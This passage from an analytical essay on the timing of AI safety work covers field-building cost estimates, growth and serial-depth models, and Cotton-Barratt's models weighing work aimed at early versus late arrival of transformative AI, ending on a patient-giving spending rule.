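| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

According to the last row, a social event produces research at a cost of about $35 per year of research. That figure is hard to believe, and it depends on how much one event changes what established researchers choose to study. CAIS warns in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* that most of the assumptions are second-hand guesses made "following a short moment of thought". The models also give no value to politicians, lobbyists or others who don't produce research. They are more useful for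 finding which assumptions matter than for ranking programmes.

One such assumption is how much later research is worth. CAIS treats research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, so one research year today is equal to about six in eight years' time, when a student now in the middle of a degree might finish a PhD. If research instead becomes 20% *more* valuable each year, as Ord's point about nearsightedness might suggest, one research year today is equal to only 0.23 of a research year then. The two views differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of training that student.

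CAIS justifies its 20% figure partly by how research topics grow. It reasons that mechanistic interpretability might have 20% more researchers now if it had started a year earlier. This reasoning holds as long as growth is exponential. Once a topic nears its ceiling, having started a year earlier would barely change its size.

A simpler estimate comes from the discussion of Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which examined a programme where newcomers join research projects. At $30,000 per new researcher and ten quality-adjusted years of work from each, $1 million buys 333 research years. If AI arrives after three years and further work has no value, the figure drops to 100 at most. Sam Holton, who worked on the assessment, doubts that such costs can be compared cleanly with those of MATS, since many people go to MATS after AI Safety Camp and both programmes then contribute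 to their careers.

### Mentors, departures and dilution

Plenty of people want to enter the field. About 2,200 applied for the summer 2026 programme at MATS, which had around 100 mentors and places for about 120 fellows. More publicity would mainly increase the number of people turned away, unless it attracted much stronger applicants. MATS has responded by moving to three programmes a year, which makes more use of its offices and staff but also needs more of its mentors' time.

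Besides mentors, the field is short of strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers, according to Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS. A critic of the AI Safety Camp assessment argued, in a comment that Holton quoted in his reply, that the main limit is the supply of research leads, who can define a useful project and guide others through it. Based on a survey of 31 leaders and hiring managers, Kidd recommended on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that field-builders look for "amplifiers", people whose main strength is helping a research team get more done, for instance by managing it.

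In the logistic model, an amplifier raises the ceiling on the field's size, while an ordinary recruit only brings the field closer to it. After ten years, the field in the example has about 5,060 people if the ceiling is 10,000, but only about 1,960 if the ceiling is 2,000.

Some trainees also leave for work that could increase the danger. A quick estimate for the nine fellowships found about 30 alumni, or 4.5%, working at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. If 80% of alumni do useful safety work, the 30 would cancel out that benefit only if each did about 18 times as much harm as a typical alum in safety work does good. That much harm is unlikely from an average engineer, but possible from someone who makes an important discovery or founds a rival company.

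Rapid growth has drawbacks even when nobody leaves. The 2022 and 2025 headcounts imply that nearly two-thirds of the people in the field in 2025 had joined in the previous three years. Newcomers bring skills the field lacked, but they have had less time to learn why earlier approaches failed, and they may have different goals. Forethought suggests subtracting the risks that a movement will fizzle out or drift in its values from its growth rate. That is reasonable for losses that would happen however fast the movement grew, but if fast growth itself causes the drift, speeding up growth also increases the amount to subtract.

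Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a movement of 10,000 people that expects to reach one million. It can gain 300 recruits through a controversial campaign that permanently puts off 1% of potential supporters. Today 1% is only 100 people, so the campaign looks like a success, but the movement will eventually be 10,000 people smaller. Twenty years after growth levels off, the movement has lost more than twice as much work as it gained from the campaign. In a 2017 foreword, he added that larger groups put more effort into coordination, so doubling a movement's size may add much less than double the value. For some problems, the best community might be quite small.

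Sam Bankman-Fried's career shows how hard it is to judge such effects in advance. In the 2021 discussion of *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, one commenter suggested that his work might attract people to effective altruism. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a year later, and a court convicted him of fraud. Bergal counts his actions among the substantial harms connected with the movement's growth, though she believes the benefits were much larger.

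### Whether the field would have grown anyway

An early recruit adds less than the growth models imply if she would have joined later without help. Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, described in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, seems encouraging, since 60% of respondents listed a programme or organisation supported by the funder's capacity-building team among their top four career influences. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). But the survey covered only people who were already in the field or likely to enter it, so it can't show how many equally interested people entered without help. One of Bergal's colleagues, who had received a career grant and a fellowship, thinks they would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but would have become useful much later.

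Conference papers suggest that a lot of growth has come from outside the dedicated field. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text had one. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth, and former trainees may publish without mentioning a programme. Even so, organised field-building seems to account directly for a small share of recent papers. The field's early work may have drawn some of the other authors to the subject, but commercial demand for controllable AI, which Krueger stresses, would have attracted many of them anyway.

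How long an addition lasts also depends on the growth curve. Suppose a programme adds 100 people to the field of 1,000. Under exponential growth, the field is 739 people larger after ten years than it would have been without the programme, and 5,460 larger after twenty. With a ceiling of 10,000, it is 266 people larger after ten years, 88 after twenty and 11 after thirty. The programme makes the field grow sooner, but the difference almost disappears once the field is full. To make a lasting difference, the programme would have to raise the ceiling, for example by adding research leads or permanent jobs, or by reducing departures.

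A programme may only bring people into the field earlier than they would have joined anyway. This matters less if AI arrives soon. If AI is three years away, someone who joins two years early adds two of the three remaining years, which is most of what a permanent addition would provide. If AI is thirty years away, the gain is only two years out of thirty. Doubt about permanence therefore most weakens the case for capacity building on long timelines, where that case otherwise looks strongest.

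## Work that more people or money cannot speed up

Some steps in a field's work have to happen in order, and hiring more people doesn't speed them up. Ord illustrates this effect, called serial depth, with a skyscraper, whose builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. Models of how a field grows usually leave this out. They count output in person-years, as if a hundred people could always do in one year what ten people do in ten.

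### Depth, size and slowness

When each step in a chain needs the result of the one before, people cannot do the steps at the same time. A task's serial depth is the number of steps in its longest chain of this kind.

A task can take a long time even if few of its steps have to happen in order. Interviewing 500 officials at one a day takes a single researcher 500 days, but 500 researchers could do it in one day. If a researcher instead needs eight three-month rounds of experiments, and can design each round only after seeing the results of the last, the work takes two years however many colleagues she has.

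A task can also take a long time because of one long step. A study that follows people for ten years has few steps, but extra staff cannot finish it in five. A task therefore takes at least as long as its slowest chain of steps. Adding workers does not shorten or remove the steps in that chain, but faster workers or better tools may shorten them, and a new method may remove some.

### Amdahl's law and the labour exponent

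Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, gives the most that extra workers can achieve. If a share *s* of the work must happen in sequence, and *N* workers split the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If a fraction *s* of a task must happen in sequence, the speed-up from adding workers approaches 1/*s* as their number grows. For example, if a fifth of the task is sequential, no number of workers can make it go more than five times as fast, so a task that takes one person ten years will take at least two.

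Economists more often use a research production function. In the version in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), technology, *A*, improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δR*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *R* is research effort, *δ* is a constant and *β* sets how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and a lower value means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. With *λ* = 0.5, doubling the staff yields about 1.4 times as much progress a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an example with the same exponent, in which a lab that quadruples its research computing doubles its research speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 3/4 for research in the whole economy, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

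| Increase in staff | Speed-up if a fifth of the work is sequential | Speed-up with *λ* = 0.5 | Speed-up with *λ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 10,000 times | 5.0 | 100 | 1,000 |

When staff doubles, Amdahl's law and an exponent of 0.75 give almost the same answer, but they differ by a factor of 200 at the bottom of the table, where nobody has any experience. The value of *λ* is also hard to measure, because long-run growth depends on the ratio of *λ* to *β*. Bloom and colleagues estimated *β* at 3.1, assuming a *λ* of 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a *λ* of 3/4 and a *β* of 2.4, which gives nearly the same ratio.

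The production function has no ceiling, so enough researchers could in principle make any amount of progress in an arbitrarily short time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise warns that the standard models may fail at extremely large amounts of labour.

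Trammell proposes that useful research effort equals the effort available, up to a ceiling set by how much effort existing methods can divide up, coordinate and recombine. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, the exponent is probably the better guide for a field of about a thousand people, and the ceiling matters more for millions of AI researchers. Neither formula covers cases where extra people slow a project down because they need so much coordination that the others get less done.

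The exponent also determines how much more labour is needed to finish sooner. Suppose ten people can finish a research programme in ten years, using 100 person-years. With *λ* = 0.5, finishing in five years takes 40 people and 200 person-years. Finishing in one year takes 1,000 people and 1,000 person-years. Cook and Corlouer's model of spending on AI risk has a parameter for how far research can run in parallel. It matters to a funder who is thinking of waiting, because doing the same research in less time takes more person-years.

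### Soares's argument about alignment research

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* ("FAI" stands for "friendly AI"), Yudkowsky (2013) suggested that research towards unsafe AI is probably easier to do in parallel than research towards safe AI. If so, faster economic growth might speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI.

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI used a similar idea against researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying that they advance alignment more. *A note about differential technological development* imagines that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Work that brings AGI two years closer makes success impossible, even if it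 also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel research.

Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Adding more people would not finish the work sooner, even though nine-tenths of it can be done in parallel, because the long pieces would still take 25 years.

The project in this example fails because it loses two years and had only one to spare. With 40 years left, the loss would do no harm, and with 20 years left, the project would fail anyway. Someone who doesn't know when AGI will arrive should estimate how likely the lost time is to make the difference. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance of having at least 25 years is 28%. If AGI comes two years sooner, the chance falls to 25%. This cuts the chance of finishing by about a tenth, which might be worth accepting if the parallel work could turn out to be the real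 bottleneck.

Soares expects research that observes existing AI systems to divide well among many researchers, but thinks theoretical work depends on finding the right concepts. He argues that fields often grow up around subtly bad concepts, until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argues, a few years of intense work by a huge field just before AGI won't be enough, and he considers even 25 years optimistic.

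Soares has also said that leading alignment researchers don't "stack". Each new one tends to take a new approach, so if every approach takes 30 years, a tenth researcher doesn't bring the solution any sooner. This conclusion depends on every approach taking exactly 30 years. If each takes a random time that averages 30 years, with the same chance of success every year, the first of ten will succeed after three years on average. If each needs at least 15 years plus a random time that averages another 15, the first of ten will succeed after about 16.5 years on average. Trying many approaches therefore shortens the wait a great deal, but never below the minimum time each one needs.

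One commenter on Soares's argument objected that all his examples are theoretical, and that engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as wartime advances show. A defender answered that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that many engineers could help at once after somebody works out how to solve it in principle. That answer is reasonable if safety needs a complete theory. Another commenter thought that a practical craft might be enough for AI of roughly human ability, and that people could then use this AI to improve the craft before building anything stronger. On that view, the serial work before AGI might take much less time.

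Other replies questioned how much time such research uses up. Building AGI may also require some steps to be done in sequence, in which case a safety researcher who contributes only to the parallel work hardly brings it closer. Some safety research also has to wait for better AI. One commenter gave the example of image-recognition networks, where people can't make sense of the internal filters in small networks but can understand most of those in larger ones. If a chain of research can't begin until the right system exists, the years before that are worth less to it than Soares's model implies.

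The argument is therefore strongest for theory that people can start now and that nothing else can replace. Both the 25 years and the one-tenth share of the work that Soares treats as serial are assumptions.

### How long institutions take

Influencing governments and the public also takes time. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. The author has to plan it, find a publisher and write it. The publisher then has to bring it out, and it takes another year or more to reach enough people. A larger advance might free up the author's time, but it would do little to shorten the other delays.

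Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. There turned out to be time, and many people who work on these risks tell him the book inspired them. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. That chance reduces the expected value of a new book by only a fifth.

Fields and organisations can take longer. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant by it. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income. Seventeen years later, it had more than 10,000 members.

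These periods overstate the unavoidable delay, since both projects were useful long before they reached their present size, and more money or staff might have made them grow faster. Credibility is harder to speed up. A group that wants officials to trust its election forecasts needs several elections to prove itself, and hiring more staff won't shorten that wait. It could hire a former official whom ministers already trust, but such a reputation takes years to earn, so the number of people who have one can't rise quickly to meet sudden demand.

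### Starting some direct work early

Work that divides up easily can wait for a warning. Suppose people learn two years in advance that transformative AI is coming, and a safety project needs eight person-years of work. If the work divides perfectly, four people can start after the warning and finish in time. If it is a chain of eight one-year steps, somebody must have completed six of them before the warning. The need to do steps in order is therefore a reason to begin some research long before most of the money or staff arrives, the exception Ord made to his advice to build capacity first.

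The same reasoning supports some kinds of capacity building. A student has to become a competent researcher before she can lead a project and train others, so a funder who wants more research leads in ten years has to support students well before then.

Nearsightedness still applies, however, and a long chain of work can start in the wrong direction. Starting with steps that several approaches share, such as working out how to measure a danger, is safer than starting with steps useful for only one design of AI.

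Ord was least sure of serial depth, and his business examples spanned a couple of years at most. But businesses are a biased sample, because they tend to choose projects that pay off within a few years and build on existing knowledge. Soares's examples, such as Einstein's general relativity, have the opposite bias. They are famous partly because they were difficult, and alignment may not need such a breakthrough. A funder might reasonably assume that most technical projects include a few years of work that must be done in sequence, and allow much longer for basic theory. With ten years left, a two-year chain of work hardly affects the plan, but an eight-year chain has to start within two years.

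### What fast AI researchers could compress

A team of AI researchers can be both larger and faster than a human team, but only the speed helps with serial steps. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* made a related point against Yudkowsky, that higher productivity can favour serial work because one person can then do in sequence what would otherwise need several people. An AI researcher that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could complete 25 years of theoretical work in six months, if the work consisted only of thinking.

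This is a large part of the case for waiting to buy AI labour, but that case assumes that people can trust the AI's safety work. The AI would also need to escape the bad concepts Soares worries about. Trammell notes that copies of one model share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

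AIs that do research could also skip much of the path from student to expert. Trammell points out that new copies can start with everything an existing one knows, and can share code and results without years of education. Coordination still affects how much a team achieves. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested teams of AI agents on several tasks, including speeding up programs that run on graphics chips. Agents that shared results and had specialised roles produced programs that took 1.9–27.5% less time to run than those from agents working independently.

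Experiments are harder to speed up. Some of the computing in a training run can't start until earlier computing finishes, so buying more chips allows more runs at once but doesn't shorten each one. Trammell says shortening a run takes technical advances such as faster chips. Experiments outside computers also take time to produce results. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that do weeks or months of reading, forming hypotheses and interpreting data in hours. Robin identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness, but doctors still need time to see whether it helps patients.

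In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones models the overall gain from AI as depending on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) uses Amdahl's law to calculate that if AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole job goes only about 65% faster. By the same formula, a five-year policy project with three years of research and two years of waiting for an election would still take two years if the research were instant.

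Elections have fixed dates, and governments usually learn to trust each other by watching what the other side does over time, but good ideas can reduce how much trust they need. In Robert Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord recalls that when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their numbers of nuclear-capable bombers, somebody eventually realised they could saw the aircraft in half in view of the other side's spy planes. Ord thinks people find such solutions only after considering a problem for a long time. AI could shorten that search considerably, but the two governments would still have to agree to the plan, cut up the bombers and check the results.

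## The argument for direct work in case AI comes early

Recruiting people, building a reputation and pursuing long chains of research all take years to produce results, and transformative AI may arrive before they do. In a 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used this to argue for doing more direct work soon. The report compares safety work for the early arrival of roughly human-level AI (within 20 years) with work for late arrival (in the 50 years after that). He argued that an hour of work aimed at early arrival might be worth more, even though almost everyone thought late arrival was much more likely.

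### Why early arrival deserves extra weight

If AI arrives late, many more people will have worked on making it safe, over more years and in a richer world. If it arrives in ten years, anyone who joins the field in 20 will be too late to help, so somebody working today is one of few contributors. Because returns diminish, an hour of her work is worth more in the early case, when less total work will have been done.

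Ord argues for putting off direct work on distant threats because people are nearsighted about them. The same nearsightedness favours focusing on the case where AI comes early, since people know more about AI that will arrive soon. Unforeseen events can also ruin long-term preparations. The main argument for focusing on the case where AI comes late is that recruitment and training would have time to multiply a person's effort.

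Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect the early case by default. Someone might reasonably give AI a 1% chance of arriving early, but if it doesn't, the chance will look like zero in hindsight. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards. He acknowledged an opposite bias toward close, concrete problems, but thought it was weaker. He also worried that a large effort aimed at early AI could make the field look silly if AI didn't arrive early, which would make it harder to get attention for the later case.

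### Logarithmic returns

How much the early case gains from having fewer contributors depends on how quickly returns diminish. In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt worked this out for problems that only need solving once, such as proving a theorem or designing an economical fusion reactor. He supposes that a problem takes a fixed amount of work, *D*, and that any smaller amount achieves nothing. Nobody knows *D*, even roughly, and his rule of thumb for such cases is that no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 person-years, has more than a 30% chance of containing it.

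Suppose that *D* lies between *x* and *y*, and that every doubling within this range is equally likely to contain it. The chance that *z* units of work are enough is

*P*(*z*) = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

The chance that one more unit makes the difference is the slope of this curve:

*P*′(*z*) = 1 / [*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)]

For example, if making AI safe takes between 100 and 1,000,000 person-years, each doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. An extra 100 person-years adds about 1 percentage point if other people do 1,000, but only about 0.1 if they do 10,000.

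*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses the same formula to show that extra effort is less likely to be decisive when people are more uncertain about the difficulty. If the range covered eight orders of magnitude instead of four, doubling the effort would add only 3.8 percentage points to the chance of success. Greater uncertainty has little effect on whether to focus on early or late arrival, because it reduces the value of work in both cases. Even if the range were twice as wide for one case as for the other, the comparison would change only by a factor of two.

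AI safety is a collection of problems, so the formula for a single problem may not fit it. Cotton-Barratt argued that a whole field should also have roughly logarithmic returns if its problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and the harder ones are not systematically more valuable. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total work then yields roughly the same benefit.

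He tested this with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers who worked on all of them at once. If returns were logarithmic, a unit of work done after the first 1,000 units would be worth a fifth as much as one done after the first 200. In his example it was worth about a quarter as much. Returns can therefore fall more slowly than the formula implies, especially when a field is running out of problems.

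### When today's work does not affect later work

The report's first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do later. The value of a unit of work, *v*, is the chance of facing a problem, *p*, times the chance that the unit solves it. By the slope formula, that second chance is proportional to *n*/*r*, where *r* is all the work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. The factor *n* is the relevance of work done today compared with work done just before AI arrives. With S for soon and L for later,

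*v*(S)/*v*(L) = [*p*(S)/*p*(L)] × [*n*(S)/*n*(L)] × [*r*(L)/*r*(S)]

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated these ratios, along with one that Cotton-Barratt needed for his second model:

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival to chance of late arrival | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
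| Total work by arrival, later to soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

The median estimates give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable as one aimed at later arrival, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely.

The estimates are weak evidence for that figure. They came from colleagues at one institute, who discussed only the probability ratio before answering. The product ranges from 0.12, using the lowest estimates, to 153, using the highest. Any one respondent may not have given all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

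The result is also sensitive to how fast returns diminish. If the chance of success rises with the square root of total work instead of its logarithm, having ten times as much work in the late case lowers the value of a unit of work by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10. The result then falls from 3.3 to 1.04, almost a tie.

Uncertainty about future attention also narrows the gap. The model uses the average of 1/*r*, which depends mostly on the years with little work. Suppose the late case is equally likely to receive 2 or 50 times as much work as the early case. The average is 26 times as much, but a unit of late-focused work is worth as much as if the ratio were 3.8, and the model's result drops to about 1.3. Someone who thinks the world might ignore AI safety for decades therefore has a good reason to work on the late case.

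### When today's work enlarges all later work

In the second model, safety work attracts more safety work. The totals for the early and late cases both grow exponentially, and raising either by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2070, so the crowding that favoured the early case in the first model no longer matters.

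One unit of work raises the total so far, *h*, by a fraction 1/*h*, so

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = [*p*(S)/*p*(L)] × [*h*(L)/*h*(S)]

With the median estimates, this is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is now about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival.

The formula also implies that an extra hour is equally valuable for either case when the work done so far is divided in proportion to the probabilities of the two cases. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, for instance, 20% of the work so far should have gone to that case. The next hour should go to whichever case has received less than its share.

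Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Today's research probably attracts some later researchers, but a field cannot grow exponentially forever. As the field nears its maximum size, the effect of an early addition stops growing, and the first model becomes more accurate than the second. The second model also assumes that work on one case does not encourage work on the other, which is unlikely when the same people and funders are involved in both.

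He concluded that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project aimed at one case often beats an ordinary project aimed at the other. He also concluded that people who work on late arrival should put a lot of effort into attracting others, because most of their value comes from doing so. He found weak support in the models for shifting more effort towards early arrival.

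### The same models with forecasts from 2026

The median ratio of 0.22 means that early arrival had about an 18% chance, excluding the possibility that AI takes more than 70 years. Some forecasters now give similar or higher chances to much nearer dates. Ord, for example, gives a one in five chance for the next five years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

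Cotton-Barratt considered his cut-off dates somewhat arbitrary and allowed for others. The last three rows of this table are new calculations, not his. They change the dates and the probability ratio, count every later date as late arrival, and keep the other 2015 medians.

| Chance of early arrival | Probability ratio | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% within 20 years (2015) | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
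| 20% within 5 years | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| 35% before 2028 | 0.54 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| 65% before 2028 | 1.9 | 28 | 5.6 |

With the other medians fixed, early-focused work is better in the first model if the chance of early arrival is above about 6%, and in the second if it is above 25%. On Ord's forecast, the two models still give different answers, almost exactly as they did in 2015, though "early" now means five years instead of twenty. On the more aggressive forecast, they give the same answer.

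However, that agreement relies on an old estimate of where past work has gone. In 2015 the median respondent thought the late case had received three times as much work as the early case. Much safety research now studies existing language models, so it is most relevant to AI that arrives soon. If the early case has now received twice as much work as the late case, late-focused work is more valuable in the second model. Early-focused work is then worth 0.27 times as much if the chance of AI arriving before 2028 is 35%, and 0.93 times as much if it is 65%.

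Whether a tenfold difference in total work is reasonable depends on the dates compared. If the amount of work keeps growing at 21% a year, the long-run trend for technical staff, the total takes 12 years to grow tenfold. A factor of ten is therefore reasonable for comparing arrival in 2028 with arrival around 2040, but too high for comparing 2028 with 2032, when the total would be only about twice as large. The factor also doesn't account for whether a particular person can contribute before 2028. A newcomer who needs two years of training cannot, and should aim at a later date no matter how high early work scores.

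### The mentoring example with diminishing returns

The same reasoning can reverse the earlier conclusion about the senior researcher. When every unit counted equally, a year of mentoring was worth 3.0 units and a year of research 1. Research still produces 1 unit no matter when AI arrives, while mentoring produces 0, 2 or 8 units depending on the timing.

Suppose the whole field will have done 10 units of work if AI arrives in two years, 40 units if it arrives in four and 400 if it arrives in ten. With logarithmic returns, each extra unit is worth 1 divided by the total.

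| Arrival | Chance | Total work by then | Score for research | Score for mentoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40% | 10 | 0.4 × 1/10 = 0.040 | 0 |
| 4 years | 30% | 40 | 0.3 × 1/40 = 0.0075 | 0.3 × 2/40 = 0.015 |
| 10 years | 30% | 400 | 0.3 × 1/400 = 0.00075 | 0.3 × 8/400 = 0.006 |
| All cases | 100% | | 0.048 | 0.021 |

Research now scores more than twice as high as mentoring. More than four-fifths of its score comes from the two-year case, in which mentoring achieves nothing. The eight units that mentoring produces in the ten-year case hardly matter, because the field has already done 400. These scores are only comparable with each other; converting them into probabilities of success would require dividing by the width of the difficulty range, as in the slope formula.

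The totals in this example grow fast, doubling each year at first and then rising by about 47% a year. If the total instead starts at 10 units in year two and grows by 21% a year, mentoring is again better, by 0.093 to 0.067. The two options tie when growth is about 32% a year. The full-time field, including people who work on policy, grew by roughly 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate research is slightly better, but the headcounts are too rough to decide between options this close.

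Faster training would make more difference. If the newcomers start producing one year after mentoring begins instead of two, they add one unit in every case, including the two-year case. With the original totals of 10, 40 and 400, the score for mentoring rises from 0.021 to 0.069, well above the score for research. So the argument for direct work is strong when the alternative is a doctoral programme, but fairly weak when the alternative is spending a few months helping an experienced engineer change fields.

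### Whether anyone is that ignorant about the difficulty

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defends logarithmic returns as a good approximation for many kinds of problem. One commenter replied that the logarithm is essentially an ignorance prior, a starting assumption for people who know little about how a problem works. People who know more can make better estimates. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, so the formula would have made the first million dollars look extraordinarily valuable. But $2 million could not pay to get vaccines to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion could make a real difference.

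A similar minimum for AI safety would undermine the case for focusing on early AI arrival. Suppose that in the mentoring example any solution needs at least 50 units of work. The field then fails if AI arrives in two or four years, whatever the researcher does. Only the ten-year case matters, and in that case mentoring is worth eight times as much as research. Soares's claim that alignment needs long chains of theoretical work implies a minimum of this kind, though one measured in years instead of person-years.

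Delaney's *What timelines to act on* makes the same point about people who are very pessimistic. Those who expect disaster unless AI comes late may do best to prepare for late arrival, when they have some chance of success. But for people who think the overall risk is low, much of the danger may come from AI arriving unusually early, so they should concentrate on that case. The logarithmic model is between these two views because, under it, extra effort has some chance of success in every case.

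Some tasks have no unknown threshold. Clearing a heap of rubbish takes roughly the same effort per tonne from start to finish, and parts of AI safety, such as running a standard test on each new model, may be similar. Returns on such work are close to linear, so the original result of 3.0 to 1 in favour of mentoring stands.

Alignment itself seems closer to the kind of problem Cotton-Barratt had in mind. It has no obvious set of similar problems to compare it with, and researchers disagree about whether it needs a new theory or a series of practical improvements. Past failures have not narrowed the range much. If 1,000 person-years have failed to solve a problem that might take up to 1,000,000, the formula rules out the easiest possibilities and raises the chance that the next unit succeeds by a third. But failure can also mean that people chose bad approaches. In *Solving Problems of Unknown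 Difficulty*, Wu models a problem-solver who cannot tell a bad idea from a hard problem, and finds that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones.

### Whether early-focused work is wasted if AI comes late

Both of Cotton-Barratt's models treat work on early and late arrival as separate. If some early-focused work stays useful when AI comes late, that work is worth more than the models estimate. In the second model with the 2015 medians, a unit of early-focused work is worth 0.66 as much as a unit of late-focused work. If 34% of the early-focused work also helped in the late case, and late-focused work did nothing for the early case, the two would be equally valuable.

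How much carries over depends on the work. When a reader asked in the discussion under *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time* what work aimed at early AI would look like, Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI, developing ways to contain it, and collecting high-quality data on human values in case AI could learn them easily. He admitted that all of these might prove useless. A study of one design loses most of its usefulness if developers switch to another, but data on human values could help with many kinds of AI.

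If AI takes longer than expected, people who worked on short timelines can still be useful even when their results are not. Forethought points out that their research builds a community that can turn to other problems. Delaney adds that switching from a short-term plan to a long-term one is easier than the reverse, because a person who learns that AI is further off has time to make a new plan. Someone unsure of the date can therefore start by preparing for early AI and lose relatively little if it comes later.

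This option is less useful for work that takes a long time to prepare. If a funder spends five years on urgent research before starting to build a field in a country with few safety researchers, that field will have had five fewer years to grow when AI arrives. Forethought gives China as an example of a place where building such a field would probably take a long time and would matter more if AI came late.

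## The case for patient giving

A donor who cannot tell whether transformative AI will come early or late can also keep the money invested and decide later. Much of the theory about this choice concerns philanthropy in general, and some theorists recommend waiting until long after most forecasters now expect transformative AI to arrive.

"Later" can mean anything from months to millennia, as *Crucial questions about optimal timing of work and donations* points out, and a donor can spend any share of their money in the meantime. For a small donation the comparison is simple. If *r* is the yearly return after inflation, waiting *t* years does more good than giving now when

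(1 + *r*)^*t* × (chance the money is still usable) × (good per dollar then ÷ good per dollar now) > 1

Suppose money earns 5% a year and the donor has a 1% chance each year of losing it all. After ten years, the expected value of the money is 1.47 times the original sum. Waiting is better unless giving opportunities become about a third less cost-effective over that time.

### A spending rule for a single funder

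A large funder also has to spread spending out, because spending a lot in one year uses up that year's best projects. Michael Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, applies a model that Frank Ramsey published in 1928 to a donor who is a cause's only funder. If the donor spends *c* in a year, the good done is

*c*^(1−*n*) / (1 − *n*)

Here *n* sets how fast returns diminish, as *η* does in Sempere and Trammell's model. Doubling the year's spending divides the value of the next dollar by 2^*n*. The donor discounts good done later at a yearly rate *d*.

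A dollar spent today does *c*(0)^(−*n*) of good. A dollar invested for *t* years grows to e^(*rt*) dollars, each doing *c*(t)^(−*n*) of good, which the donor discounts by e^(−*dt*). On the best plan the two amounts are equal, since otherwise the donor could do better by moving a dollar from one date to the other. Spending must therefore grow at a rate of (*r* − *d*)/*n* a year. If the donor always spends a share *s* of the capital, both capital and spending grow at *r* − *s*. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

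*s* = *r* − (*r* − *d*)/*n*

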